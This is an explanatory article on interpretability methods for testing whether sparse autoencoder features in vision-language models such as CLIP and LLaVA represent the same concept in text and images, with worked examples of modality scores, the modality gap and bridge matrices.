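# Measuring whether a sparse dictionary feature is shared between text and images

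## What it means for a dictionary feature to be shared between text and images

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret the activations of a larger one, which are the long lists of numbers it computes for each input. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are easy to describe. For example, one is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code.

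Many current models take images as well as text, and some of their features are active on both. A feature might respond to the word "dog" and also to photographs of dogs. This can happen for several quite different reasons, so it doesn't establish that the model has a single representation of dogs for both modalities (kinds of input). If a feature does represent the same thing in both, a label worked out from text examples would also hold for images, and a monitor that uses the feature to detect dangerous content in text would also detect it in images. Otherwise, the monitor could fail on images without anyone noticing.

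### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $a$ for one activation vector of the larger model. In the notation of Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, the SAE computes

$$z = \Pi(aW + b), \qquad \hat{a} = zD.$$

The encoder, with weights $W$ and biases $b$, gives every feature a score. The sparsity step $\Pi$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the result is the code $z$. Its entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is active, or "fires", when $z_i$ is above zero. Each row $d_i$ of the dictionary $D$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The reconstruction $zD$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ so that $zD$ comes close to $a$.

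Three versions of the sparsity step are common. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. This alone can leave many features active, so training adds a penalty on the total activation. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, averaging $k$ per input, so one input may use more than $k$ features and another fewer.

Suppose a dictionary has four features, and an input gives them the scores 3.0, −0.5, 1.2 and 0.4. ReLU yields the code (3.0, 0, 1.2, 0.4). TopK with $k = 2$ yields (3.0, 0, 1.2, 0). If $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, the reconstruction from the TopK code is (3.0, 1.2). For BatchTopK, add a second input with scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0. With two inputs and $k = 2$, BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores across both inputs, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so three features are active for the first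 input and one for the second.

The fourth feature has a score of 0.4 on the first input under all three activation functions, yet it is active under ReLU and BatchTopK and zero under TopK. A zero in the code means only that the score fell short of some cutoff. The activation may still have a component along that feature's direction, which matters when scores for images are systematically higher or lower than scores for text.

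### One vector per input, or one per patch and token

Researchers measure features in two kinds of model, and "the feature fires on this image" means something different in each.

A dual encoder such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each maps its whole input to a single vector, called an embedding, in a common space, and training pulls the embedding of an image towards that of its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the same arrangement, with one dictionary for both image and text vectors. With one vector per input, each feature has exactly one activation per image and one per caption. The drawback is that a dog, a beach and a frisbee in the same image are all mixed into one vector.

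A multimodal language model processes image patches and text tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a simple one for their experiments in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. Its CLIP image network turns a picture into 256 vectors, a linear adapter converts them to the input format of the language model Gemma-2-2b-it, and these go before the user's text in the sequence. LLaVA and Qwen-VL have the same general design. An SAE inside such a model gives each position its own code, and *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) treats patches and tokens as equivalent units for this purpose.

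An image then has 256 activations of the dog feature, and the analyst needs a rule for combining them into one number. The choice of rule can change how the image compares with a caption. Suppose the feature reaches 8 on ten patches and 0 on the other 246, while in a twelve-token caption it reaches 8 on the word "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The image and caption both score 8 if the analyst takes the maximum, but the image scores 0.31 and the caption 0.67 if the analyst takes the mean.

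A patch vector also doesn't reliably represent what is in its own patch. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, using models built on Gemma-2-2B with an adapter they had trained to suit a text dictionary. They checked whether the position where an object's feature was strongest lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, but in only 20.1% with CLIP. A "cat" feature that fires on a patch of carpet may therefore be responding to a cat elsewhere in the picture.

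### The modality gap

Since CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, one might expect a photograph of a dog to sit next to the words "a photo of a dog". It does not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the common space, and they named the separation the modality gap. A usual measure of its size is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

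$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \right\rVert,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and the $i$-th text, scaled to length one. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces the gap to only a few of the embedding's dimensions. That might suggest an easy repair, namely to subtract each modality's average. Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the difference in averages does explain most of the gap, but that the two clouds of points still differ in distribution.

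Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found it in untrained networks and argued that training preserves it. In the experiments in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, however, the gap emerged even when training started without one. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic account of the gap.

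In an SAE, the gap shifts feature scores. Suppose a feature's score rises by 0.5 whenever a dog is present, in a picture or in a caption, its bias is −0.6, and the gap adds 0.3 to every image's score but nothing to any text's. A dog photograph scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the feature fires, but a dog caption scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it does not. Papadimitriou and colleagues give an explanation of this kind for features that fire on one modality even though their directions barely distinguish the two. Most features in their CLIP dictionaries are one-modality features.

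Multimodal language models have a related mismatch, because the adapter's output differs from the word vectors the language model was trained on. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started from SAEs for a text-only language model and continued training them on the multimodal model built from it. Training on image tokens rotated the early-layer dictionaries further from their starting point than training on text tokens did.

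### The claim about Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs' training data contained no images. Surprisingly, some of the features still fired on pictures of the thing they fired on in text.

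The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. More abstract features also responded to both text and images. One responded to discussions of software backdoors and to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Another responded to insecure code and to images of people getting past security measures.

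Text-only training makes this evidence stronger. An SAE trained on both modalities could in principle build one feature from two unrelated clusters, one of images and one of text. An SAE trained only on text cannot do that, so the overlap must already be present in the model's activations.

The study leaves open how common or exact the overlap is. Templeton and colleagues picked the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than at random. These examples show that a feature can fire on a fitting picture, but not how often it fires on unfitting ones or how many of the millions of features carry over. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded how well firing matched a feature's description on a scale from 0 to 3, but the roughly 1,000 activations per feature came from text. The causal experiments also used text prompts. Raising the bridge feature to ten times its maximum led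 the model to describe itself as the bridge. This shows what the feature does in a written conversation, but the study did not test its role when the model processes a photograph.

Templeton and colleagues noticed that some features fired strongly on many images regardless of their content. They removed every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature ranked first among the remaining features for a picture of the bridge. The filter is reasonable, but the need for it means that the raw list of features active on an image is a poor guide to what the image shows.

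Later work on open models partly supports the claim. Venhoff and colleagues kept Gemma's weights frozen so that SAEs already trained on its text activations would still fit, then applied those SAEs to the image positions. They measured the reconstruction error, the share of features active, and how often GPT-4o judged that at least one of the three strongest features had a description matching the picture. All three measures converged only around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the text dictionary described image vectors badly. Kravets and colleagues saw the same late convergence in Gemma but none in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, unless they trained the adapter specifically to produce it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports, as a preliminary and qualitative result, that in LLaVA 1.5 the most active features for pictures of an object class overlapped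 with those for text about it in most classes examined. Whether text features carry over to images thus depends on the model and the layer, and Templeton and colleagues looked at only one layer of one model.

### Four senses of "shared"

Part of the difficulty is that "shared" can mean several things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that text and image representations can have the same label but differ in direction or causal role. An invented example helps distinguish these meanings. An analyst labels a feature "dog" after reading its strongest text examples, then runs it on 1,000 images and 1,000 captions.

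**The feature fires on both modalities.** It is active on 90 of the images and 95 of the captions, so it is shared in the weakest sense. The analyst did not have to look at the images to establish this.

**The feature fires on the same concept in both.** A feature should meet at least this standard to be called shared. The analyst now inspects the 95 captions and 90 images that activate the feature. Of the captions, 90 mention a dog. Of the images, 80 show a lawn and only 25 show a dog. The feature still fires on about as many captions as images, but it tracks dogs in text and grass in images, perhaps because people photograph their dogs outdoors. It would have met this standard if 85 of the 90 images had shown dogs.

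**The concept has the same direction in both.** A single feature has a single decoder direction, but the model may place "dog" along different directions for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in four dual encoders in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, and matched features across the two by how closely their activations correlated on captioned photographs. They then measured the cosine distance between the matched directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have smaller distances, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances did not cluster near zero.

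Some of this distance could be noise from training two separate dictionaries. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained an SAE on the same embeddings with different random seeds, rarely used features changed drastically, but the most-used ones matched at 0.92 out of 1. For common concepts, noise that small would not explain a distance of 0.42.

If the image and text directions for the dog concept are the same distance apart, the angle between them is about 55 degrees. A single feature pointing halfway between them is about 27 degrees from each, which is close enough to fire on dogs in both modalities and pass the test of concept. But it can reconstruct only 79% of the squared length of the dog component in either modality, and the remaining 21% is error. A dictionary with spare features can avoid this error by using one feature for images and another for text, which is called a modality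 split.

**It has the same effect on the model's output for both.** Suppose that in some multimodal language model the directions do coincide. The analyst removes the feature's contribution, an operation known as ablation, and watches the probability of the answer "dog". On a written riddle it falls from 0.80 to 0.30. On a photograph with the question "What animal is this?" it goes from 0.90 to 0.89. The feature is active on the photograph, for the right reason and along the right direction, and the answer hardly depends on it. (A dual encoder writes no answers, so there the comparable measurement is the change in similarity between an image and a text.)

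A direction that stands for a concept in text need not work as that concept on image tokens. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in LLaVA-NeXT by steering, which here meant adding a direction to the model's image tokens to change its descriptions of images. Directions computed from images of two object classes shifted the descriptions towards the target class, but directions computed from the classes' names in text did no better than random ones. These directions were not SAE features, so the experiment does not show that any particular SAE feature fails in this way.

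Meeting a stronger one of the four senses also doesn't guarantee meeting the weaker ones. In the modality gap example, a dog raised the score equally in text and images, but the feature fired only on images. That feature could have the same direction for both modalities and still fail the weakest test.

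## How much of a feature's firing comes from images

A feature is shared in the weakest sense if it fires on both text and images. That includes a feature that fires on one in ten captions but only one in a million images, so researchers also measure how much of a feature's activation comes from images. This calculation needs no labels and usually no pairing of images with captions, so an analyst can run it on a whole dictionary at once.

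### The modality score

Papadimitriou and colleagues call this fraction the modality score. For feature $i$ it is

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]$ is the feature's average activation over all images, including those on which it is zero, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]$ is the same average over texts. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one with equal averages scores 0.5. A feature that never fires has no score, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

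Dhimoïla and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, use the same formula with squared activations:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i^2]}.$$

Under the Iso-Energy Assumption, the feature for a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation, or "energy", in text and images. Papadimitriou and colleagues use "energy" for the plain average activation, so their values are not comparable with energies defined this way.

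The choice of average can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature responds more to images or to text. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of images, always at strength 3, and on 6% of captions, always at strength 1.

| Measure | Images | Captions | Fraction from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Mean activation | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 | 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared activation | 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 | 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 | 0.75 |

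The feature looks like a text feature if the analyst counts firings and like an image feature if they square the activations. The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know. For a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature fires, frequency matters most. The mean activation measures how much of the feature's decoder direction the SAE adds to its reconstructions on average. If that direction has length one, the mean square is the average squared length of the contribution, which is in the same units as the reconstruction error.

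Squaring also makes the score sensitive to a few extreme inputs. If one additional image in every 10,000 activated this feature at strength 100, the score based on the mean would rise from 0.50 to 0.54, but the score based on the mean square would rise from 0.75 to 0.95.

All three measures also depend on how often the concept occurs in each modality. Suppose grass appears in 30% of images but only 5% of captions, and a grass feature reaches strength 1 every time in both. All three measures give it a score of 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86, although it responds to grass the same way in both modalities. The data model behind the Iso-Energy Assumption avoids this problem by treating an image and its text as coming from the same set of concepts, as if a caption mentioned everything in the picture. Real captions omit most of what is in the picture, so a shared feature can still have unequal energy in the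 two modalities.

### Averaging the ratio over pairs

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, take the ratio separately for each image and its caption, and only then average. Their Modality Dominance Score for feature $d$ over $M$ pairs is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}| + |z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}.$$

The measure was devised for the individual dimensions of CLIP's embeddings and then applied to SAE features. It uses absolute values because the embedding dimensions can be negative. It was computed on about 15,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned images.

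The Modality Dominance Score gives every pair the same weight, however strong its activations. Suppose one pair has activations of 9 on the image and 1 on the caption, and another has 1 on the image and 3 on the caption. The mean activations are 5 for images and 2 for captions, so the modality score is 0.71. The per-pair ratios are 0.90 and 0.25, so the Modality Dominance Score is 0.58. It is lower because the first pair's strong image activation has less influence on it.

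An SAE feature is zero on both sides of most pairs, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for those pairs. If the analyst leaves out these silent pairs, the feature in the table above has a Modality Dominance Score of 0.25. If the analyst counts each silent pair as 0.5, the score is about 0.48. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common way to avoid division by zero, makes each silent pair count as zero and lowers the score to 0.02 or less. A sparse feature's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst handled silent pairs.

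Yan and colleagues sort features into three classes by comparing each score with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores in the model:

- text-dominant, if $R(d) < \mu - \sigma$;
- cross-modal, if $\mu - \sigma < R(d) < \mu + \sigma$;
- image-dominant, if $R(d) > \mu + \sigma$.

Because the cutoffs move with the distribution, they correct for a general tilt, such as the tilt towards images in the scores of CLIP's own dimensions. However, a label then describes a feature only relative to the others in the same model. If the scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a nearly balanced feature at 0.45 is labelled text-dominant. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a feature at 0.85 is labelled cross-modal, even though it gets most of its activation from images.

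Yan and colleagues checked the classes by setting each class's dimensions to zero in the embeddings of a larger CLIP model, then training simple classifiers on what was left. Deleting 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 0.776 to 0.750, while deleting 426 random ones lowered it to 0.757. Deleting 554 text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on text from 0.713 to 0.683, compared with 0.693 for random ones. As expected, deleting the dominant dimensions reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones, but only by one percentage point or less, and the test did not use an SAE.

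Yan and colleagues call cross-modal features the majority, but they deleted only 44 in this experiment. The three groups of features add up to 1,024, the number of dimensions they give for CLIP's embeddings. Cutoffs at one standard deviation could leave only 44 features between them only if nearly all the others lay almost exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the experiment probably used different cutoffs.

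### Unequal amounts of images and text

COCO has about five captions for every image. The modality score accounts for this by averaging activations within each modality before comparing the two. With 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, the feature in the table has a total activation of 6,000 on images and 30,000 on captions, so summing activations instead of averaging them would lower its score from 0.50 to 0.17.

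*From Flat to Hierarchical* uses roughly these numbers of images and captions, and corrects for the imbalance by multiplying the text energy by 1/5. Normalising each modality separately gave the same overall pattern. The factor of 1/5 is right for totals. Averages already account for the imbalance, so applying the factor to them would correct twice and move the same feature from 0.50 to 0.83.

Averaging does not help when a feature is so rare that it may be missing from the sample by chance. Suppose a feature fires on one input in 50,000, in images and captions alike. Its expected number of firings is two on the 100,000 images and ten on the 500,000 captions. If the firings are independent, there is a 13.5% chance that it fires on none of the images and scores 0, like a feature that responds only to text.

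The mix of data used to train the SAE also affects how many features each modality gets. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, ranging from five image embeddings per text embedding to the reverse. The more common modality ended up with more features of its own, but the features with the most energy stayed much the same. A count of image features and text features therefore partly reflects the training data, and is weaker evidence about the model than the scores of the highest-energy features.

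In multimodal language models the imbalance is larger, because an image takes up hundreds of positions in the sequence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAEs to LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA-family model, using 50,000 images with questions. Each image took up 575 tokens, so the data contained 28.4 million image tokens and only 3.2 million text tokens. A feature that was equally active on every token would get 90% of its total activation from images. Rajaram and colleagues recommend balancing the numbers of text and image tokens during training so that the dictionary captures features of both.

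The usual way to correct for differing token counts when measuring a feature is to average its activation over tokens. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which represents an image as 24 × 24 = 576 patches. For each image with its question and answer, they averaged a feature's activation over the patches and, separately, over the text tokens.

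Averaging per token also distorts the score. In the earlier example, a dog feature reached 8 on ten of an image's 256 patches and on one of a caption's twelve tokens. Its score is 0.91 from the totals, 0.32 from the averages and 0.50 from the maxima. The average makes the feature look mainly textual because the dog fills only a small part of the picture. The maximum avoids this, but a single stray patch out of 256 is enough to make the feature's response to an image look strong.

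Averaging within each text first also changes the result. If a feature fires only once, at 5, in a 10-token text and never in a 90-token text, its average over all 100 tokens is 0.05. The averages for the two texts are 0.5 and 0, and their mean is 0.25, five times as high. Lanza and colleagues average within each text, which gives short and long texts the same weight. Naghashyar and colleagues use a firing frequency that divides by the total number of tokens in the dataset, so long texts count for more.

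Naghashyar and colleagues use another measure to find features that prefer visual input. They calculate each feature's "visual energy", which is its mean squared activation on vision inputs, and keep every feature above a small cutoff. This removes features that never respond to images, and nearly half of the features had a visual energy of exactly zero. But visual energy doesn't account for activation on text, so it can't establish a preference alone. A feature could pass the cutoff while being a hundred times more active on text.

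### Scores in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2

Papadimitriou and colleagues computed the modality score for every feature in dictionaries trained on four models. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 are dual encoders, and AIMv2 is an autoregressive vision-language model, trained to predict the next element of a sequence. For each model, they used 600,000 COCO embeddings scaled to length one.

In all four models, the most common scores are 0 and 1, though some features score around 0.5. The pattern is much sharper when features are weighted by energy, because nearly all the energy belongs to features that fire almost exclusively on one modality.

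Weighting by energy can change a histogram completely. In a hypothetical dictionary of ten features, eight have a score of 0.5 and a mean activation of 0.01. The other two have a mean activation of 1, and one fires only on images and the other only on text. The eight balanced features make up 80% of the unweighted histogram but only 4% of the weighted one. Real dictionaries also concentrate their energy in a few features. In the one that Papadimitriou and colleagues examined most closely, 512 of 4,096 features had about 99% of the energy, so an unweighted histogram mainly shows features that the SAE hardly uses.

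The scores of rarely used features are worth discounting because another training run might not produce those features. In the retraining test described earlier, the average match between dictionaries was 0.92 for the most-used features but only 0.16 across all features.

However, some rare features had a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. Someone looking for a particular dangerous concept will often be looking for a rare feature, and the weighted histogram shows little about those. A few features that are active on nearly every input of one modality can also dominate the histogram.

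*From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports the two peaks for standard SAEs on the same four models, so the peaks do not depend on one team's training settings. SAEs of other designs, however, yield more scores near 0.5. All of these results are for embeddings of whole images and whole captions, so we cannot tell from them how the scores are distributed over the patches and tokens of LLaVA or Qwen-VL.

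A score near 0 or 1 also doesn't establish that the feature's direction is specific to one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this separately by projecting image and text embeddings onto each feature's direction and measuring how accurately the projections distinguished images from text. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The features with the most energy generally had accuracies near 1, but a substantial number were close to 0.5, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2.

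The sparsity step can make a feature with a nearly neutral direction fire on only one modality, like the dog feature in the earlier example, which fired only on images. Papadimitriou and colleagues plot a real feature for which only texts pass the cutoff, so its score is 0.

### Where to draw the line

To count shared features, an analyst has to decide how far from 0.5 a score can be. Dhimoïla and colleagues call a feature "bimodal", meaning active in both modalities, if its score is between 0.05 and 0.95. A feature with 94% of its energy on images therefore counts as bimodal. Its energy on images is almost 16 times its energy on text, far from the equal energies of the Iso-Energy Assumption.

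Dhimoïla and colleagues set the cutoff at a point where pairs of features labelled "image-only" still contributed little to the match between an image and its caption. In each pair, one feature is active on the image and the other on the caption. If both features really are image-only, the pair should contribute almost nothing, because neither should fire on captions. With a narrower band around 0.5, more features with some text activity are labelled "image-only", and the contribution of these pairs grows.

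This procedure keeps the one-modality classes pure but makes the bimodal class very broad. That suits a study of what one-modality features do. Someone who wants to be confident that a feature is shared needs a narrower bimodal class, perhaps one limited to scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

Dhimoïla and colleagues reply that their results are not very sensitive to the cutoff, because most scores lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1. If so, moving the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.8 reclassifies few features, and totals for the whole dictionary hardly change. This is convincing for the totals, but the label of an individual feature at 0.94 still depends on the cutoff. The argument also holds only where scores cluster. Yan and colleagues found a continuous spectrum of scores for the raw dimensions of CLIP, where any fixed cutoff would split features that are nearly alike.

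The same numerical cutoff may also set quite different standards in studies that use different versions of the score. Suppose a feature fires equally often on images and captions, with a constant strength in each, and scores 0.95 by mean square. Its energy on images is then 19 times its energy on text, so its activations are $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as strong. By plain mean, the same feature scores 0.81. If the feature instead fires with the same strength in both modalities and differs only in how often it fires, a score of 0.95 by mean square is also 0.95 by plain mean.

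### What a score of 0.5 leaves open

A feature can have a balanced score and still represent different things in text and images. The feature described earlier, which tracked dogs in text and lawns in images, fired on 90 of 1,000 images and 95 of 1,000 captions. Its score by firing frequency is therefore 90 / 185 = 0.49, which is almost perfectly balanced.

Refining the average cannot fix this, because the modality score depends only on the list of activations on images and the list of activations on texts. Shuffling the activations among the images would not change the score, so it cannot depend on what the images show.

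The Modality Dominance Score uses image-caption pairs, but it also can't show whether a feature fires on an image and its own caption together. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on 5% of images and 5% of captions. If it always fires on both members of a pair, the average ratio is 0.5 because every active pair has that ratio. The average is also 0.5 if the feature never fires on both, because half of the active pairs then have a ratio of 1 and the other half have a ratio of 0.

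Dhimoïla and colleagues call a feature "unimodal" or "bimodal" according to when it fires, and "modality-specific" or "cross-modal" according to the information it carries. In their standard SAEs, some unimodal features carried cross-modal information, so the two pairs of terms are not interchangeable.

Lanza and colleagues labelled features by comparing written descriptions of them rather than by using a ratio. For each of the first 5,000 features of an SAE in LLaVA-NeXT, they took the five samples with the highest average activation on image patches and the five with the highest on text tokens. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, then tried to write a description from each set. They called a feature multimodal if the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another dual encoder, both gave its two descriptions a similarity above 0.8. Otherwise, they assigned the feature to the modality whose description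 better fitted the examples it was written from. This produced 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features. A feature labelled "visual" may well be active on text too.

Of the 249 features whose text and image descriptions were compared, 223 met a similarity cutoff of 0.7, 132 met 0.8 and only 23 met 0.9. Many features that fire on both modalities may therefore respond to different things in each, though how many depends heavily on the cutoff. Even matching descriptions are uncertain evidence of a shared feature. LLaVA-72B was given the question and answer when it described the images, and the images when it described the text, so the descriptions could match because of this accompanying material.

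## Whether a feature fires on an image and on its own caption

The modality score does not depend on which image belongs with which text. Paired inputs, such as photographs and their captions, add that information. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 1,000 photographs and on 50 of their 1,000 captions. If the 50 captions belong to the 50 photographs, the feature is probably responding to something each photograph and its caption have in common. If they belong to 50 other photographs, it is probably responding to different things in the two modalities. Chance alone would produce an overlap of two or three pairs.

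### The bridge matrix

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure co-activation for every combination of two features and multiply it by the cosine between their decoder directions. The result is the bridge matrix

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{img}}^{\top} z_{\text{txt}}\right] \odot \left(DD^{\top}\right),$$

where $z_{\text{img}}$ and $z_{\text{txt}}$ are the codes of an image and its caption, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. With decoder directions of length one, a single entry is

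$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{img},i}\, z_{\text{txt},j}\right] \cdot \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Take a dictionary with three features. The first fires on dogs in both modalities, the second only on pictures of beaches, and the third only on captions that mention a beach. The two beach directions have a cosine of 0.6, and the dog direction is perpendicular to both. The codes for four pairs are:

| Pair | Image code | Caption code |
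|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Dog in a house | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Empty beach | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Kitchen | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The dog feature's entry with itself lies on the diagonal of the matrix. Its average product is (2 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 1.5, and the cosine of a direction with itself is 1, so the entry is 1.5. The entry for the two beach features lies off the diagonal. Their average product is (1 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 2, and their cosine is 0.6, so the entry is 1.2. The dog feature on images also co-activates with the beach feature on captions, because one of the dogs is on a beach. Their average product is 1, but their cosine is 0, so the entry is 0.

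The cosine is meant to remove accidental links between features that merely appear together, but it only works if their directions are close to perpendicular. Surfboards and waves often appear together, and if a model gives them similar directions, the bridge matrix will still link them.

The entries of this matrix add up to 2.7, the average dot product between an image's reconstruction and its caption's. These are always equal because the dot product expands into one term for each pair of features. Each entry therefore measures how much a pair of features contributes to the similarity between images and their captions, which a dual encoder's training increases for matching pairs.

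A feature that fires on only one modality has a diagonal entry of zero. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, call a dictionary "modality-split" if no feature is ever active on both an image and a text. Every diagonal entry is then zero, and any link between images and captions must connect two different features. Real dictionaries are not completely split, but their most-used features fire almost exclusively on one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many-to-many links between related image and text features, so a feature with a zero on the diagonal may still be linked to several features in the other modality.

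The product of co-activation and cosine can hide how two features are linked. An entry of 0.01 could come from a co-activation of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.1, which means the features often fire together but have nearly perpendicular directions. It could also come from a co-activation of 0.01 and a cosine of 1, which means they share a direction but rarely fire together. It is therefore better to look at the two factors separately when studying a particular pair of features.

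### Correlation instead of the raw product

The average product also depends on how often features fire. In this comparison, every feature has strength 1 when it is active:

| Features | Firing frequency of each | Co-activation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Perfectly linked | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

By co-activation, the unrelated features look 25 times as strongly connected as the linked ones. Lee and colleagues avoid this by using the correlation between feature $i$ on images and feature $j$ on captions:

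$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{img},i}\, z_{\text{txt},j}] - \mathbb{E}[z_{\text{img},i}]\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{txt},j}]}{\sigma_{\text{img},i}\;\sigma_{\text{txt},j}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a feature's activation. For the unrelated features, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. For the linked ones it is 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the denominator is also 0.0099.

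*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* describes the first factor of the bridge matrix as a cross-covariance. A covariance subtracts the product of the averages, as the numerator above does, but the bridge matrix formula does not. The raw product is still the right choice for measuring how much two features contribute to similarity, but correlation is better for deciding whether they respond to the same inputs.

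Rare features can correlate perfectly by chance. Suppose 1,000 image features and 1,000 text features each fire on exactly one of 100,000 image-caption pairs. Even if the firings are random, about ten of the million combinations of an image feature and a text feature will fire on the same pair and have a correlation of 1. Lee and colleagues excluded features that never fire but kept rare ones, so some of their highest correlations could be coincidences. Requiring a minimum number of firings would remove most of these, as would checking the correlation on new pairs.

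One of their experiments does test the matches on new data. They trained separate SAEs on CLIP's image and text embeddings from CC3M, then matched the features one to one to maximize total correlation. They used the matched codes to search for the captions of COCO images. The top result was correct for 16.0% of images, compared with 0.0% before matching, when the feature numbers in the two dictionaries were unrelated. Many of the matches must therefore be real, although the test compares whole codes and so cannot confirm any particular match.

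Lee and colleagues tested only dual encoders, and leave models such as LLaVA, which have many activations per image and caption, to future work.

### Shuffling the captions

To see how much co-activation would occur by chance, an analyst can give each image the caption of another randomly chosen image and measure again. Shuffling breaks the link between an image and its caption without changing how often or how strongly a feature fires in either modality, so the average product becomes roughly the product of the two averages. The average product stays at 0.25 for the unrelated features in the table but falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the linked ones. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the result varies by chance. With COCO, an image's five captions should be shuffled as a group, because otherwise some images will receive another of their own captions.

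Dhimoïla and colleagues compared matching and random pairs for whole embeddings. They also found that CLIP, given 256 candidates, ranked the correct partner first in 97% of cases on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and in 71% on COCO. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain pair-specific information, but these figures do not show which features carry it. To find out, the analyst has to shuffle the captions and recompute each feature's co-activation.

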